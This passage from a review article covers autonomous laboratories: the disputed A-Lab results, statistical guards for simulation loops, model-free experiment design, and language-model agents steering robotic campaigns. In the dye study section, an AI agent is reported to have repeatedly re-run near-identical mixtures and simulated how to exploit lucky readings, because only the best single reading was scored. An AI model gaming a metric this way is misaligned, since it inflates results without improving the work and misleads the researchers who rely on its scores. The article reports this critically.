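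*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023; title as corrected) describes how the A-Lab did this without people. Machine-learning models trained on known crystals proposed which compounds a powder contained and in what proportions, and an automated refinement checked the proposal. The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so the software simulated them from computed structures. The synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder. If it did not, and the recipes drawn from the literature had run out, an active-learning algorithm used the identified products to choose another recipe.

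Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised serious concerns on X about the quality of the analysis. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a full re-examination, published in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered the 41 compounds and two more that the laboratory's team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. According to the paper, the laboratory had misidentified most of them, and the few it identified correctly were already known.

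Leeman and colleagues' main explanation is disorder. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, sodium and potassium atoms share one set of positions at random. Standard DFT calculations cannot handle a position that is part sodium and part potassium, so the database of predicted materials lists only ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions. An ordered structure in the database may look like a new compound when the real material is a known disordered one. They think this happened with two thirds of the claimed successes.

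If two elements have similar numbers of electrons, their ordered and disordered arrangements give almost the same X-ray pattern. The ordered structure usually has lower symmetry, which adds adjustable parameters to the refinement, so it can fit slightly better even when it is wrong. Leeman and colleagues recommend the usual remedy for this overfitting, which is to prefer the simpler model unless the improvement is meaningful.

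They also object that the laboratory looked only for evidence of its target. If a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z together to make XYZ, the pattern might come from leftover ingredients or from known compounds such as XY and YZ. Anyone claiming a new material has to rule these out. Leeman and colleagues found that mixtures of known compounds often explained the A-Lab's patterns better. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinements were at a "completely novice human level".

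Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

*Nature* later published a correction, which the trade press reported in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, which meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel". The team also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The team dropped one more compound because they had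 mistakenly included it in the training data. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede much of the argument about novelty, but they and Leeman and colleagues still disagree about what the samples contained. Szymanski and colleagues say that a satisfactory fit requires the target in each of the 36 cases. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. Definitions do not explain the disagreement over samples in which Leeman and colleagues saw only mixtures of known compounds.

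In a closed loop, a false success ends the search for that target, and a misidentified by-product distorts the choice of the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic reading may not fully resolve mixtures, but they consider it generally reliable for the main component, which guides that choice.

Noticing the problem required knowledge of crystals, but not of how the A-Lab's models learned. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that AI systems will need training to handle atoms sharing positions, and that until then a knowledgeable person has to analyse the data. Software could at least try to explain every pattern with known compounds before accepting a new compound. But Leeman and colleagues note that many known disordered compounds are missing from the standard crystal database, so this check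 would miss some of the cases that caused the problem.

Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that computational tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. He gives the example of a supposedly novel compound predicted by Microsoft's generative model MatterGen, and says the compound was already in the model's training data.

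### Conformal calibration

Several automatic guards for simulation loops come with mathematical guarantees. Conformal prediction, which Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, explain and then modify, corrects the size of a model's uncertainty. It needs a calibration set of *N* cases with known DFT forces that the model did not train on. For each case, the software divides the actual force error by the stated uncertainty σ:

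*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = |predicted force − DFT force| / σ<sub>*i*</sub>

To cover a fraction 1 − α of cases, it sorts these scores and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score, *q*, multiplies every later uncertainty. With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, *q* is the 90th smallest score, and the chance that a new error lies within *q*σ is between 90% and 91%. If *q* is 2.5, a stated uncertainty of 0.04 eV/Å becomes 0.10 eV/Å.

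The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but it assumes that the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. A closed loop tends to violate this assumption because it selects cases unlike earlier ones and changes the model with each refit. Ho and colleagues warn that ordinary conformal prediction is highly sensitive to such shifts.

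The coverage is also only an average. Suppose 90% of atoms sit in ordinary surroundings, where the intervals contain the true value 99% of the time, and 10% sit near defects, where they contain it 9% of the time. The overall coverage is the intended 90%, but the intervals are almost useless near the defects. Because every uncertainty gets the same multiplier, the order of the candidates does not change, and a loop that runs DFT on the ten most uncertain arrangements would choose the same ten as before.

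One improvement is to calibrate each class of atoms separately, which gives a guarantee for each class but needs enough data in all of them. Ho and colleagues go further and train a small neural network to set the multiplier according to each atom's surroundings. On their tests, this strengthened the relation between uncertainty and error by an order of magnitude. However, they fit the multiplier to the observed errors instead of enforcing a coverage level, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

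### Limiting the error that DFT does not check

Ryu and colleagues instead address how to decide which molecular arrangements in a large pool need DFT when a pretrained potential is available. Their software describes each arrangement's geometry with 350 numbers and predicts the potential's error. Arrangements with a predicted error above a threshold go to DFT, and the rest keep the potential's values.

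The user chooses how much error is tolerable, for instance a tenth of the potential's average error per molecule. Calibration then finds the highest threshold that satisfies

(*L*<sub>1</sub> + … + *L*<sub>*n*</sub> + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the error left unchecked in calibration molecule *i*, *B* is a cap on the error that any one molecule can contribute, and ε is the tolerable error. The extra *B* allows for the worst that the next molecule could bring.

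Suppose the average error is 1 unit per molecule, ε is 0.1 and *B* is 5. With 999 calibration molecules, the unchecked errors can total at most 95 units, or about 0.095 per molecule. With 99 molecules, the limit is 5 units, or about 0.05 per molecule. With 39, *B* alone exceeds the allowance of 4 units, so every arrangement goes to DFT.

With this method, a bad error predictor leads to more DFT calculations but does not break the guarantee. If the predictor is useless, the calibration step sends nearly everything to DFT. An operator therefore doesn't need to understand the predictor to rely on the guarantee. With a tolerance of 30%, the predictor used by Ryu and colleagues sent 7% and 14% fewer arrangements to DFT than the committee methods they compared it with, under the same guarantee. The reduction was largest when the user's version of DFT differed from the one behind the potentials,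 which is where the members of a committee share their errors.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to an average over molecules and calibration sets. One unlucky calibration set can leave more error than the user wanted.
- It counts very large errors only up to a cap, so it can't rule out a rare disaster.
- It assumes that new molecules are exchangeable with the calibration molecules, and that the potential stays frozen. A loop that fine-tunes the potential would need to calibrate again.
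- Mixing two sources of energies can create new errors. If the potential is 0.2 eV too high for two shapes of a molecule, the difference between them is right. If DFT replaces only one of the values, the difference is off by 0.2 eV.

### Random audits

Kang and colleagues propose a check that remains valid while the model changes. After the software decides to accept a force, it randomly chooses whether to run DFT on that step anyway, for example with a probability of 5%. The result comes too late to change the accepted force, but the software may use it to train later versions of the model.

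If the audits find no force error above the tolerance over 1,200 accepted steps, the share of bad steps is below 4.84% with 95% confidence. Had there been 59 bad steps, the chance that the audits missed all of them would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, just under 5%. About 60 DFT calculations are enough to establish this. Kang and colleagues prove a more general bound that allows for detected errors and holds at every point in the run. It doesn't require exchangeability, because the randomness comes from the random choice of steps to audit, not from the data.

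Audits estimate how often the loop goes wrong, but they do not show which unchecked steps were bad, and they will usually miss a rare event that lasts ten steps. They also do not test whether the force tolerance was the right thing to control. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring with a slightly wrong model of the spring's stiffness. They gave the software a correct limit on the mismatch, which it used to calculate how long the model could be used between reference calculations. None of the 29,647 unchecked intervals had a force error above the tolerance, compared with 6.2% under a fixed schedule. Yet the system's true energy had risen by 52% on average by the end, because small force errors kept pushing the weight in the direction it was moving.

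### Which failures still need a person

Fixed routines can catch four kinds of problem. Counting how many errors fall inside the stated intervals can reveal an uncertainty that is wrong by a roughly constant factor. A randomly drawn test set can reveal a test score inflated by the loop's own choice of data. Repeating recipes can reveal a wrong noise level, and measuring a control sample can reveal a drifting instrument. The operator does not need to know how the model learns to use these routines, but someone with design or supervisory skill has to build them in and set their limits.

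In a laboratory loop, the same routines can also do much of the diagnosis. If new results keep falling far from the model's predictions and the control sample's measurements are changing, the instrument is the likely cause. If the control is steady but repeats of the same recipe give different results, the model's noise level is probably wrong. If both look fine, the problem may be the kernel or an unrecorded variable. Software could then try a few other kernels, but deciding that the model lacks an important variable takes someone who understands both the chemistry and the fit.

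A missing energy minimum and a disordered crystal mistaken for an ordered one are harder to catch automatically, because the evidence is missing from the data or from the alternatives the software considers. A specialist in the material is most likely to notice these errors, and a machine-learning expert without that background could easily miss both.

Two tasks still clearly require an understanding of the fit: recognizing when a committee agrees only because its members share the same training, and judging whether a guard's assumptions still hold after the loop has moved to new molecules or changed its model. Random audits reduce the need for both, since they compare accepted forces with DFT whatever the model does. But if an audit finds too many bad steps, someone still has to work out whether the potential needs different data, a different uncertainty estimate or a different design.

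## Loops that run without a trained statistical model

A loop without a surrogate model has no kernel to set and no uncertainty estimates to calibrate. It can follow a fixed search rule, fit a law that chemists already trust, or use logic to rule out hypotheses. All three approaches are older than today's self-driving laboratories, and in their basic forms none needs a Gaussian process or a neural network.

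### Direct search

Direct search chooses the next experiment by comparing earlier results, without fitting a model to them. The simplex method, a form of direct search, can be done with pencil and paper. For two variables, it starts with three experiments, which form a triangle on a plot of their settings. It then drops the experiment with the worst result and tries its mirror image across the line joining the other two.

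Suppose a reaction gave these yields:

- 60 °C for 20 minutes: 42%
- 70 °C for 20 minutes: 50%
- 60 °C for 30 minutes: 47%

The worst result came from 60 °C and 20 minutes. The midpoint of the other two settings is 65 °C and 25 minutes, so the mirror image of the worst setting is 70 °C (2 × 65 − 60) and 30 minutes (2 × 25 − 20). If that reaction yields 56%, the triangle has moved toward higher yields. The worst corner is now 60 °C and 30 minutes, and its mirror image is 80 °C and 20 minutes. When a move brings no improvement, the software shrinks the triangle and continues.

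Mathematicians call such methods derivative-free because they use only the results, not the slope of the response. Running one takes no machine-learning skill, but a chemist has to choose the starting points and the step size.

The simplex keeps only its current corners, so it usually moves toward the nearest peak, even if another is higher. Suppose the yield peaks at 60% near 70 °C, falls to 30% at 90 °C and peaks again at 85% near 110 °C. A small triangle that starts at 60 °C will normally settle on the lower peak. Bayesian optimization can miss the higher peak too, but it still scores 110 °C fairly high while its model is uncertain there. The simplex also cannot take the midpoint of two solvents.

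### Factorial designs

In a factorial design, each variable gets a low and a high setting, and the robot runs every combination. Two variables need four experiments:

| | Little catalyst | More catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40% | 44% |
| High temperature | 50% | 70% |

The average yield is 60% at high temperature and 42% at low temperature, so heating adds 18 points on average. Extra catalyst adds 12 points on average. But heating adds only 10 points with little catalyst and 26 with more, so the two variables interact. A chemist who changed one variable at a time from the top-left corner would have seen gains of 10 and 4 points and expected a yield of 54% from both changes together, but the actual yield is 70%.

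To make this a loop, the software moves the centre of the design in the direction of improvement and runs another design there. This can take too many experiments, because a full two-level design needs 64 runs for six variables, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Fractional designs reduce the number by running only a chosen subset. Eight runs can estimate the separate effects of seven variables, but only if the interactions between them are negligible, which they are not in the catalyst example.

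### A benchmark that Bayesian optimization lost

Nick Sahinidis, an optimization researcher at Georgia Tech, thinks that laboratories rely too much on Bayesian optimization. In *Data-driven Optimization* (2026), he accepts that it suits problems with few variables and a smooth response, but argues that it struggles in real materials campaigns, which often have dozens of variables, hard physical limits, noisy measurements and a tight budget. He favours partitioning methods, which divide the search space into regions, sample them, and then subdivide those that look promising or remain poorly explored.

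A benchmark compared 42 optimization programs on 502 test problems with one to 300 variables. Within 2,500 evaluations, Bayesian optimization solved about 9% of the problems, while a new partitioning method called branch-and-model solved 81%. Eight complementary programs together solved 88%.

The gap is large, but the benchmark doesn't test his claim about tight budgets, because its 2,500 evaluations are about 100 times the 24 recipes of the green dye campaign. Gaussian processes also become slow to refit with thousands of results, which may have hurt Bayesian optimization here but would not matter in a campaign of 50 experiments. The one-page abstract omits which Bayesian programs took part and what counted as a solution. Sahinidis also reports using a different kind of optimizer to tune six variables in a solar cell, but gives no efficiencies.

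Branch-and-model itself fits models to parts of the search space, so the result isn't an argument for giving up fitted models either. The benchmark is better evidence against using Bayesian optimization by default than it is for using a simplex.

Random choice, the simplest method, needed three to four times as many measurements as the adapted Bayesian optimizer in the enzyme test by Rapp and colleagues, but it did about as well as the standard version of the optimizer.

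### Fitting a known law

Chemists often know the form of the law that governs a process and lack only its constants. In a simple decomposition, the fraction of a compound left after time *t* is exp(−*kt*). The rate constant *k* depends on the absolute temperature *T* as

*k* = *A* exp(−*E* / *RT*)

where *R* is the gas constant. Only *A* and the activation energy *E* are unknown, so two experiments are enough for a first estimate.

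Suppose 80% of the compound survives an hour at 300 K, and 40% survives an hour at 320 K. The rate constants are −ln(0.8)/60 = 0.0037 and −ln(0.4)/60 = 0.0153 per minute, and their ratio gives an *E* of about 56 kJ/mol. The law predicts a rate constant of 0.053 per minute at 340 K, so about 4% of the compound would survive an hour at that temperature.

The law also helps choose the next experiment. The surviving fraction is most sensitive to *k* at *t* = 1/*k*, which is about 19 minutes at 340 K. A measurement at that time is 2.8 times as sensitive as one after an hour. The robot runs the 19-minute experiment, the software refits *A* and *E* to all three results, and the loop continues until the constants are precise enough.

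A Gaussian process with a length scale of 10 K would be of little use at 340 K, because the correlation with the nearest result is only 0.14. The law can extrapolate because its form already includes a great deal of chemical knowledge, but that form can be wrong. If 70% of the compound survived the 19 minutes instead of the expected 37%, no choice of *A* and *E* would fit all three results well. Either a measurement would be faulty or the reaction would follow a different law. Fitting the two constants takes only the statistics that chemists learn as students, but if the law is wrong, a chemist has to propose another.

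Software can sometimes revise a model's form as well. In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*, Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019) used such cycles to improve a biological model of yeast. Their system, which *High-throughput metabolomics for the design and validation of a diauxic shift model* describes as semi-autonomous, used growth curves to infer changes in a network of genes that regulate one another. Such revisions still need checking against other kinds of observation.

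Atomistic simulation has a trusted law in quantum mechanics, but running DFT at every step is usually too slow.

### Choosing experiments by elimination

When the possible answers are separate hypotheses, software can work out which ones each experiment would rule out. Suppose yeast makes an amino acid in 16 steps, each with its own enzyme, and a mutant cannot grow because one of the enzymes is missing. Feeding the mutant the product of step 8 restores growth if the missing enzyme is from steps 1 to 8, and does nothing if it is from steps 9 to 16. Either result eliminates half the hypotheses, so four such experiments find the enzyme. Testing the products in order from step 1 takes more than eight experiments on average.

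The Robot Scientist project applied this idea to a pathway with 17 genes in baker's yeast. The software held a logical model of the pathway and a list of hypotheses about what each deleted gene did. *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the three rules the team compared for selecting experiments: minimizing the expected cost of reaching the answer, taking the cheapest available experiment, and choosing at random. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the expected-cost rule was competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always taking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Because the task was to rediscover known biology, the software could reason from a correct model of the pathway.

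### Adam's search for missing genes

The team then built Adam, a room-sized robot that could start up to 1,000 yeast-growth experiments a day. Adam studied enzymes that yeast must have but whose genes nobody had identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the machine, and the team's *Supporting Online Material* follows one enzyme, abbreviated 2A2OA, through the whole process. This enzyme helps yeast make the amino acid lysine.

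1. *Finding the gap.* The software searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for reactions with no known gene and kept those whose loss should affect growth.
2. *Proposing genes.* It looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms. For 2A2OA its database had one, from the rat. The software found three yeast genes with similar sequences and proposed that each of them encodes the enzyme. Logicians call this step abduction, which means inferring a fact that would explain what is already known.
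3. *Deducing a test.* If a gene encodes 2A2OA, yeast without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast to nutrients near that step in the pathway. Adam had three such nutrients in stock, including lysine itself.
4. *Running the test.* Each 96-well plate held a two-by-two factorial design of normal or mutant yeast, with or without the nutrient, in 24 wells per combination. The layout balanced out differences between parts of the plate.
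5. *Judging the result.* The software fitted smooth growth curves and tested whether the mutant's response differed from that of normal yeast.

The growth data supported all three genes, as did the researchers' own later laboratory tests. A public database already listed one of the three for this enzyme.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Sparkes and colleagues report that the experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with high confidence, and that earlier papers already supported another six, so these six served as a check on the method.

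One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. The software proposed that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and all 11 nutrients tested had the predicted effect on the mutant. But biologists already knew that the gene helps to control other enzymes, which could explain the same growth patterns. Adam's model of metabolism contained no control mechanisms, so its hypotheses did not include this explanation, and more machine-learning skill would not have supplied the missing biology. The A-Lab dispute was also partly about an alternative that the software could not evaluate.

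The purely logical method of generating hypotheses was also hard to scale. It worked for 17 genes but was too inefficient for a model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes, so the team replaced it with the sequence search in step 2. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) has since applied logic-based active learning to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* that is 90 times as complex as the original yeast pathway.

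Adam did use trained models in step 5, where random forests (collections of decision trees trained on data) distinguished the mutant's response from the normal one. The team checked these classifications with classical statistics, so a version without random forests seems feasible.

### The Chalmers yeast system

A newer system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, from a team that includes Adam's lead researcher, Ross King, combines logic with several trained models. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) applied inductive logic programming, in which software searches for general rules that describe many known examples, to a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. This produced 735 rules, which the team calls logic programs. One of them identifies mutants that tolerate lithium poorly.

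The team then used linear regression to link the rules to amino-acid levels measured in 4,678 mutants. This produced 1,933 links across 16 amino acids, each a candidate hypothesis. One connected the lithium rule to low arginine levels, which suggests that extra arginine should help yeast survive lithium.

For each amino acid it investigated, the system chose the hypothesis with the largest weight. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the experimental plan, and a person checked it for safety. Robots then grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared it for chemical analysis. People still made stock solutions and moved some plates and files between machines.

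Extra arginine made little difference to the lithium-treated yeast. Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses in all. The added nutrient changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction for three and in the opposite direction for three, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. On this small sample, the system was useful for finding interactions but predicted their direction no better than chance. Only the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine succeeded at every stage. Arginine built up inside the cells as intended and made them more sensitive to caffeine.

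One result led to a new experiment. The software fitted another regression to data from an experiment with formic acid, and the fit pointed to the compound aminoadipate. Adding aminoadipate partly rescued yeast from formic acid, increasing growth by about 7% for each millimole per litre. The team had not seen this effect reported before, but cautions that both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which may distort the measured interaction. The system also tested one hypothesis using only stored data, which didn't support it, so the team could give it a lower priority for laboratory time.

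### Where machine learning begins

It is hard to say which of these methods an AI could use if it had to know nothing about machine learning. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning because it derives general rules from examples, even though people can read those rules. Fitting *A* and *E* to decomposition data is a form of model training because the software adjusts parameters until the errors are small. King describes BACON, an early AI program that rediscovered scientific laws by fitting equations to numbers, as using machine learning. Even the average effects in a factorial design are the coefficients of a simple regression.

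A ban on fitting any parameters to data would therefore stop an AI from drawing a calibration line for a plate reader. A narrower rule would allow only parameters with a physical meaning, such as an activation energy. It would permit rate laws but exclude the random forests used to evaluate Adam's experiments and the regression used to rank the Chalmers hypotheses. Gaussian processes would be borderline, since a length scale in degrees has some physical meaning.

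Another rule would withhold only the knowledge of how to train large neural networks. The AI could still use every method in the decomposition, factorial and Adam examples, as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization. This rule would hinder science far less, but the AI would retain the general principle of adjusting parameters to reduce error, which applies both to a rate law with two constants and to a network with billions of weights.

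## Language-model agents as the ones who choose and fit

In most of the loops described so far, people set up the learner and fixed software ran it. A language-model agent can do both jobs. An agent in this sense is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools, such as a robot or a Python interpreter, read the results and call more. It can take three places in a closed loop:

- It can propose the experiments itself, using the earlier results in its prompt.
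- It can set up an existing optimizer and leave the individual choices to that.
- It can write the code that fits the model.

Proposing experiments doesn't require fitting a model. Setting up an optimizer means making the decisions that people usually make once per campaign, and writing the fitting code means designing the learner. Language models have been able to write such code for some time. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (2025), Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write the experiment-design code for an active-learning loop and used it without manual revisions.

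### Proposing experiments without a fit

Chepkasov and colleagues describe a system by Wang and colleagues in which a language model with fixed weights suggested experimental conditions in plain language. A text-matching program found the closest candidate in a fixed list, and the software added that candidate's recorded result to the prompt. The system did not refit a model or estimate uncertainty. On four materials datasets, it usually found the best candidate before testing 30% of the list. Random selection tests about half the list on average before finding the best candidate, so the system saved fewer tests than a comparison with testing the whole list would suggest.

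It is unclear how much such a system learns from the results and how much it relies on its training data. One of the four datasets, on membrane stiffness, was not in the language model's training data, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the model understands trends in materials. But the training data could still have included a lot about membranes in general. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct test by Gupta and colleagues, who replaced the measured results with randomly shuffled ones. The agents performed about as well as before, so the results can hardly have guided their choices.

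Prior knowledge helps less when a problem is unlike the published chemistry. Müller and colleagues also describe a catalyst search with 25 variables, in which Cooper and colleagues gave a language model and a team of experts 160 experiments each. The language model kept to a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts explored more widely, and their best catalyst was more active on average than those from two runs of the language model. However, the experts spent 34.7 hours on reasoning, while the language model spent about one.

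### Claude Opus 5 against Bayesian optimization

The Livermore dye study let an agent choose among all three roles. Qin and colleagues set three target colours by measuring random mixtures. For each target, they ran one campaign with Bayesian optimization and one with Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. Each campaign tested 48 mixtures, one at a time, over about four hours without human help.

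The prompt presented an abstract problem with inputs called *x* and outputs called *y*, so the agent could not use prior knowledge of colour. It had the full history of its campaign in one conversation. Before each proposal, it could run Python with common statistics packages and BoTorch, the optimization library used in the Bayesian campaigns. It had no access to the web or to data from other campaigns.

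A mixture counted as a match if its absorbance at all three wavelengths was within the plate reader's stated accuracy. The errors below are root-mean-square differences in absorbance.

| Target | Mixtures until a match, Bayesian optimization | Mixtures until a match, agent | Lowest error, Bayesian optimization | Lowest error, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
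| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The agent matched every target sooner than the Bayesian optimizer, although the optimizer eventually got about twice as close on target 2. The agent took an average of 19 seconds per proposal, and the three campaigns cost $20.83 in language-model fees.

All three agent campaigns began with equal parts of the four liquids, followed by each liquid on its own. For target 1, the agent then reasoned about the effect of the yellow dye and found a match with its tenth mixture. It first ran Python in the next round, and only to print a table. It therefore reached the target without fitting code, though it may have done rough arithmetic in its reasoning.

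Target 3 needed more modelling. A straight-line fit in round 6 failed because one of the absorbances levelled off as the amount of dye increased. The agent then tried curves that level off, including the Michaelis–Menten curve from enzyme chemistry:

*y* = *Vx* / (*K* + *x*)

If *V* is 3 and *K* is 50 microlitres, then 50 microlitres of dye give an absorbance of 1.5 and 250 microlitres give 2.5. A straight line from zero to the second point would predict only 0.5 at 50 microlitres. The agent also used Hill curves, which add an exponent to change the shape of the bend. It matched the target in round 11, two rounds after it first tried these curves.

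The agent never used Bayesian optimization, although BoTorch was available. It fitted curves with only a few constants, closer to a chemist's rate law than to a Gaussian process. It also checked whether the readings were drifting, gave recent results more weight and tested whether the errors in different outputs were related. Nobody made these supervisory checks during the Bayesian campaigns.

Late in each campaign, the agent concluded that the remaining error was noise and began repeating nearly identical mixtures, hoping for a favourable reading. For target 3, it ran simulations to find how best to exploit lucky readings, but this did not reduce the error. The study recorded the best single reading, so repeating a mixture could improve the score without improving the mixture. For example, if readings scatter by 0.003 around a true error of 0.010, the lowest of 20 readings will typically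 be about 0.004. A chemist would report the average instead. The agent found all three matches before its long runs of repeats, so the repeats don't explain why it found matches faster.

### How much the dye result proves

Qin and colleagues ran each method only once per target. If the two methods were equally good, the agent would still win all three comparisons one time in eight.

The starting mixtures also favoured the agent. The Bayesian optimizer had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose to begin with five. Not counting these, the optimizer needed nine mixtures for target 1 and 22 for target 2, and the agent needed five and 18. On each target, the different starting sets account for seven mixtures of the agent's 11-mixture lead. This correction is rough because the random mixtures also gave the optimizer useful data.

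The Bayesian optimizer used the library's default kernel and noise model, and nobody could intervene when its third campaign settled on red mixtures. So the study compared a learner under constant supervision with one that had none. Simple curves also suit the task, because absorbance rises smoothly and predictably as dye is added.

Two of the five team members co-founded and work for Trilobio, which makes the robot. They have a commercial interest in showing that the robot works, but this does not obviously favour either optimizer. Qin and colleagues say that a more confident conclusion may need further experiments.

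### An agent that sets up the optimizer

La Agente Óptima, from a team led by the University of Toronto, leaves most routine choices to Bayesian optimization. A coordinating agent discusses the goal with the user, and a specialist agent writes a program that runs the campaign and calls a ready-made optimization service. The coordinating agent then runs the program and can revise the campaign when something goes wrong.

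The agents choose the variables, their ranges and the objective. By default, an existing package, BayBE, then selects the surrogate and the acquisition function by its own rules, so much of the learner's design comes from BayBE's developers.

In one test, Müller and colleagues asked for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The specialist's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible value. One early suggestion failed because it needed more ethanol than the equipment could supply, and the penalty pushed the next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol, away from the best region. Two later measurements failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, near the best results so far, and the program recorded those as 180° too.

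An experimentalist found that a lamp had shifted slightly, which stopped the camera software from detecting the edge of the droplet. Nobody told the agent about the lamp, but when it reviewed the results, it recognized that failed measurements are missing data, not bad results. It proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results and retried failed measurements, and the operator approved it.

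The best angle fell from 71.4° to 68.1°, and then to 67.8° in a final experiment that the agent chose without the optimizer. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients. It deserves credit for correcting the faulty rule, although the rule came from its own specialist. The correction required distinguishing a failed reaction from a failed reading, as any careful chemist would, but no knowledge of how the surrogate fits its data.

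A longer campaign optimized a light-driven reaction that attaches a fluorine-containing group to a molecule. The agent planned six varied starting experiments, and Bayesian optimization chose the next 14 to improve both the yield and a "green score" the agent had devised. When the operator dropped the green score as a goal, the agent transferred the results to a new campaign with three more experiments. The yield rose from 30.0% in the best starting experiment to 58.8%.

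People using Bayesian optimization on the same robot reached a 70.9% yield in 50 experiments, and 63.9% by the time they had spent as much on consumables as the agent. The agent's campaign was 13% cheaper overall, even with $109.55 in language-model fees, because it stopped after 23 experiments. Its best recipe also used much less reagent. It didn't beat the human-directed campaign on yield, although some of its experiments pursued a second goal. The operator sent 69 messages during the campaign, so the agent had considerable supervision.

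In the computer-only tests, the agent's most useful correction was to its search space. It was designing metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal units and organic links, and only 420 of the 2,800 combinations in its first list could be built. The agent detected this and rebuilt the list, keeping the earlier successes as data. The best score then rose only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502.

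### When the agent wrote its own optimizer

Müller and colleagues also compared four versions of the system on two tasks, all using the language model GPT-5.4. In one task, the agent had to find the peak of the Ackley function, a formula with six variables and many false peaks. A perfect score was 1. The other task used a table of 1,728 measured reactions, and the agent saw a reaction's yield only after choosing it. Each version ran three times on each task, with 60 experiments per run.

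| Version | Who wrote the fitting code | Average final score, Ackley function | Reaction runs that reached 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes a program that calls the optimization service | Package developers | 0.77 | 3 of 3 |
| Main agent writes that program | Package developers | 0.56 | 3 of 3 |
| Main agent calls the service step by step, without writing code | Package developers | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |
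| Main agent writes its own Bayesian optimizer | The agent | 0.41 | 1 of 3 |

In these tests, the agent that wrote its own optimizer did clearly worse on both tasks than the agents that wrote a program around the ready-made one. This may be because it put in less work. Its runs took about two minutes and cost $0.26 on average, compared with 11 minutes and $1.61 for the specialist version.

The version that could not write code reached a 90% yield in every reaction run, after an average of 45 experiments, compared with 25 for the specialist version. Müller and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to having to pass every suggestion and result back and forth by hand. If so, the problem was bookkeeping rather than machine-learning skill, but three runs per task are too few to be sure.

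Setting up the optimizer does seem to matter. The team also gave the specialist's job to eight language models, all with access to the same optimization service. Average final scores on the Ackley function ranged from 0.36 to 0.77, with two or three usable runs per model. GPT-5.4 had nearly the best score, but the team had developed the system around it. The specialist had to both design the campaign and write working code, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference came from knowledge of machine learning.

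### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein recipes

The GPT-5 protein campaign had a far larger budget. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells (the *lysate*) instead of living cells. The reaction mixture also contains DNA that encodes the protein, salts, energy sources and other reagents.

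People chose this goal, the protein and the limits on each experiment. GPT-5 chose the recipes, 78 to a plate and four copies of each. Validation software checked that the robots could carry out each design. GPT-5 then received the results, interpreted them in notebook entries and designed the next plates. It wrote the first round from memory, without any data, and got data-analysis packages only in the fourth of six rounds. Over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates.

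Smith and colleagues made many of the corrections themselves, some at GPT-5's prompting. According to early notebook entries, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, with a typical variation of more than 40% on some plates. The researchers then diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the median variation fell to 17%. They also bought many of the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested.

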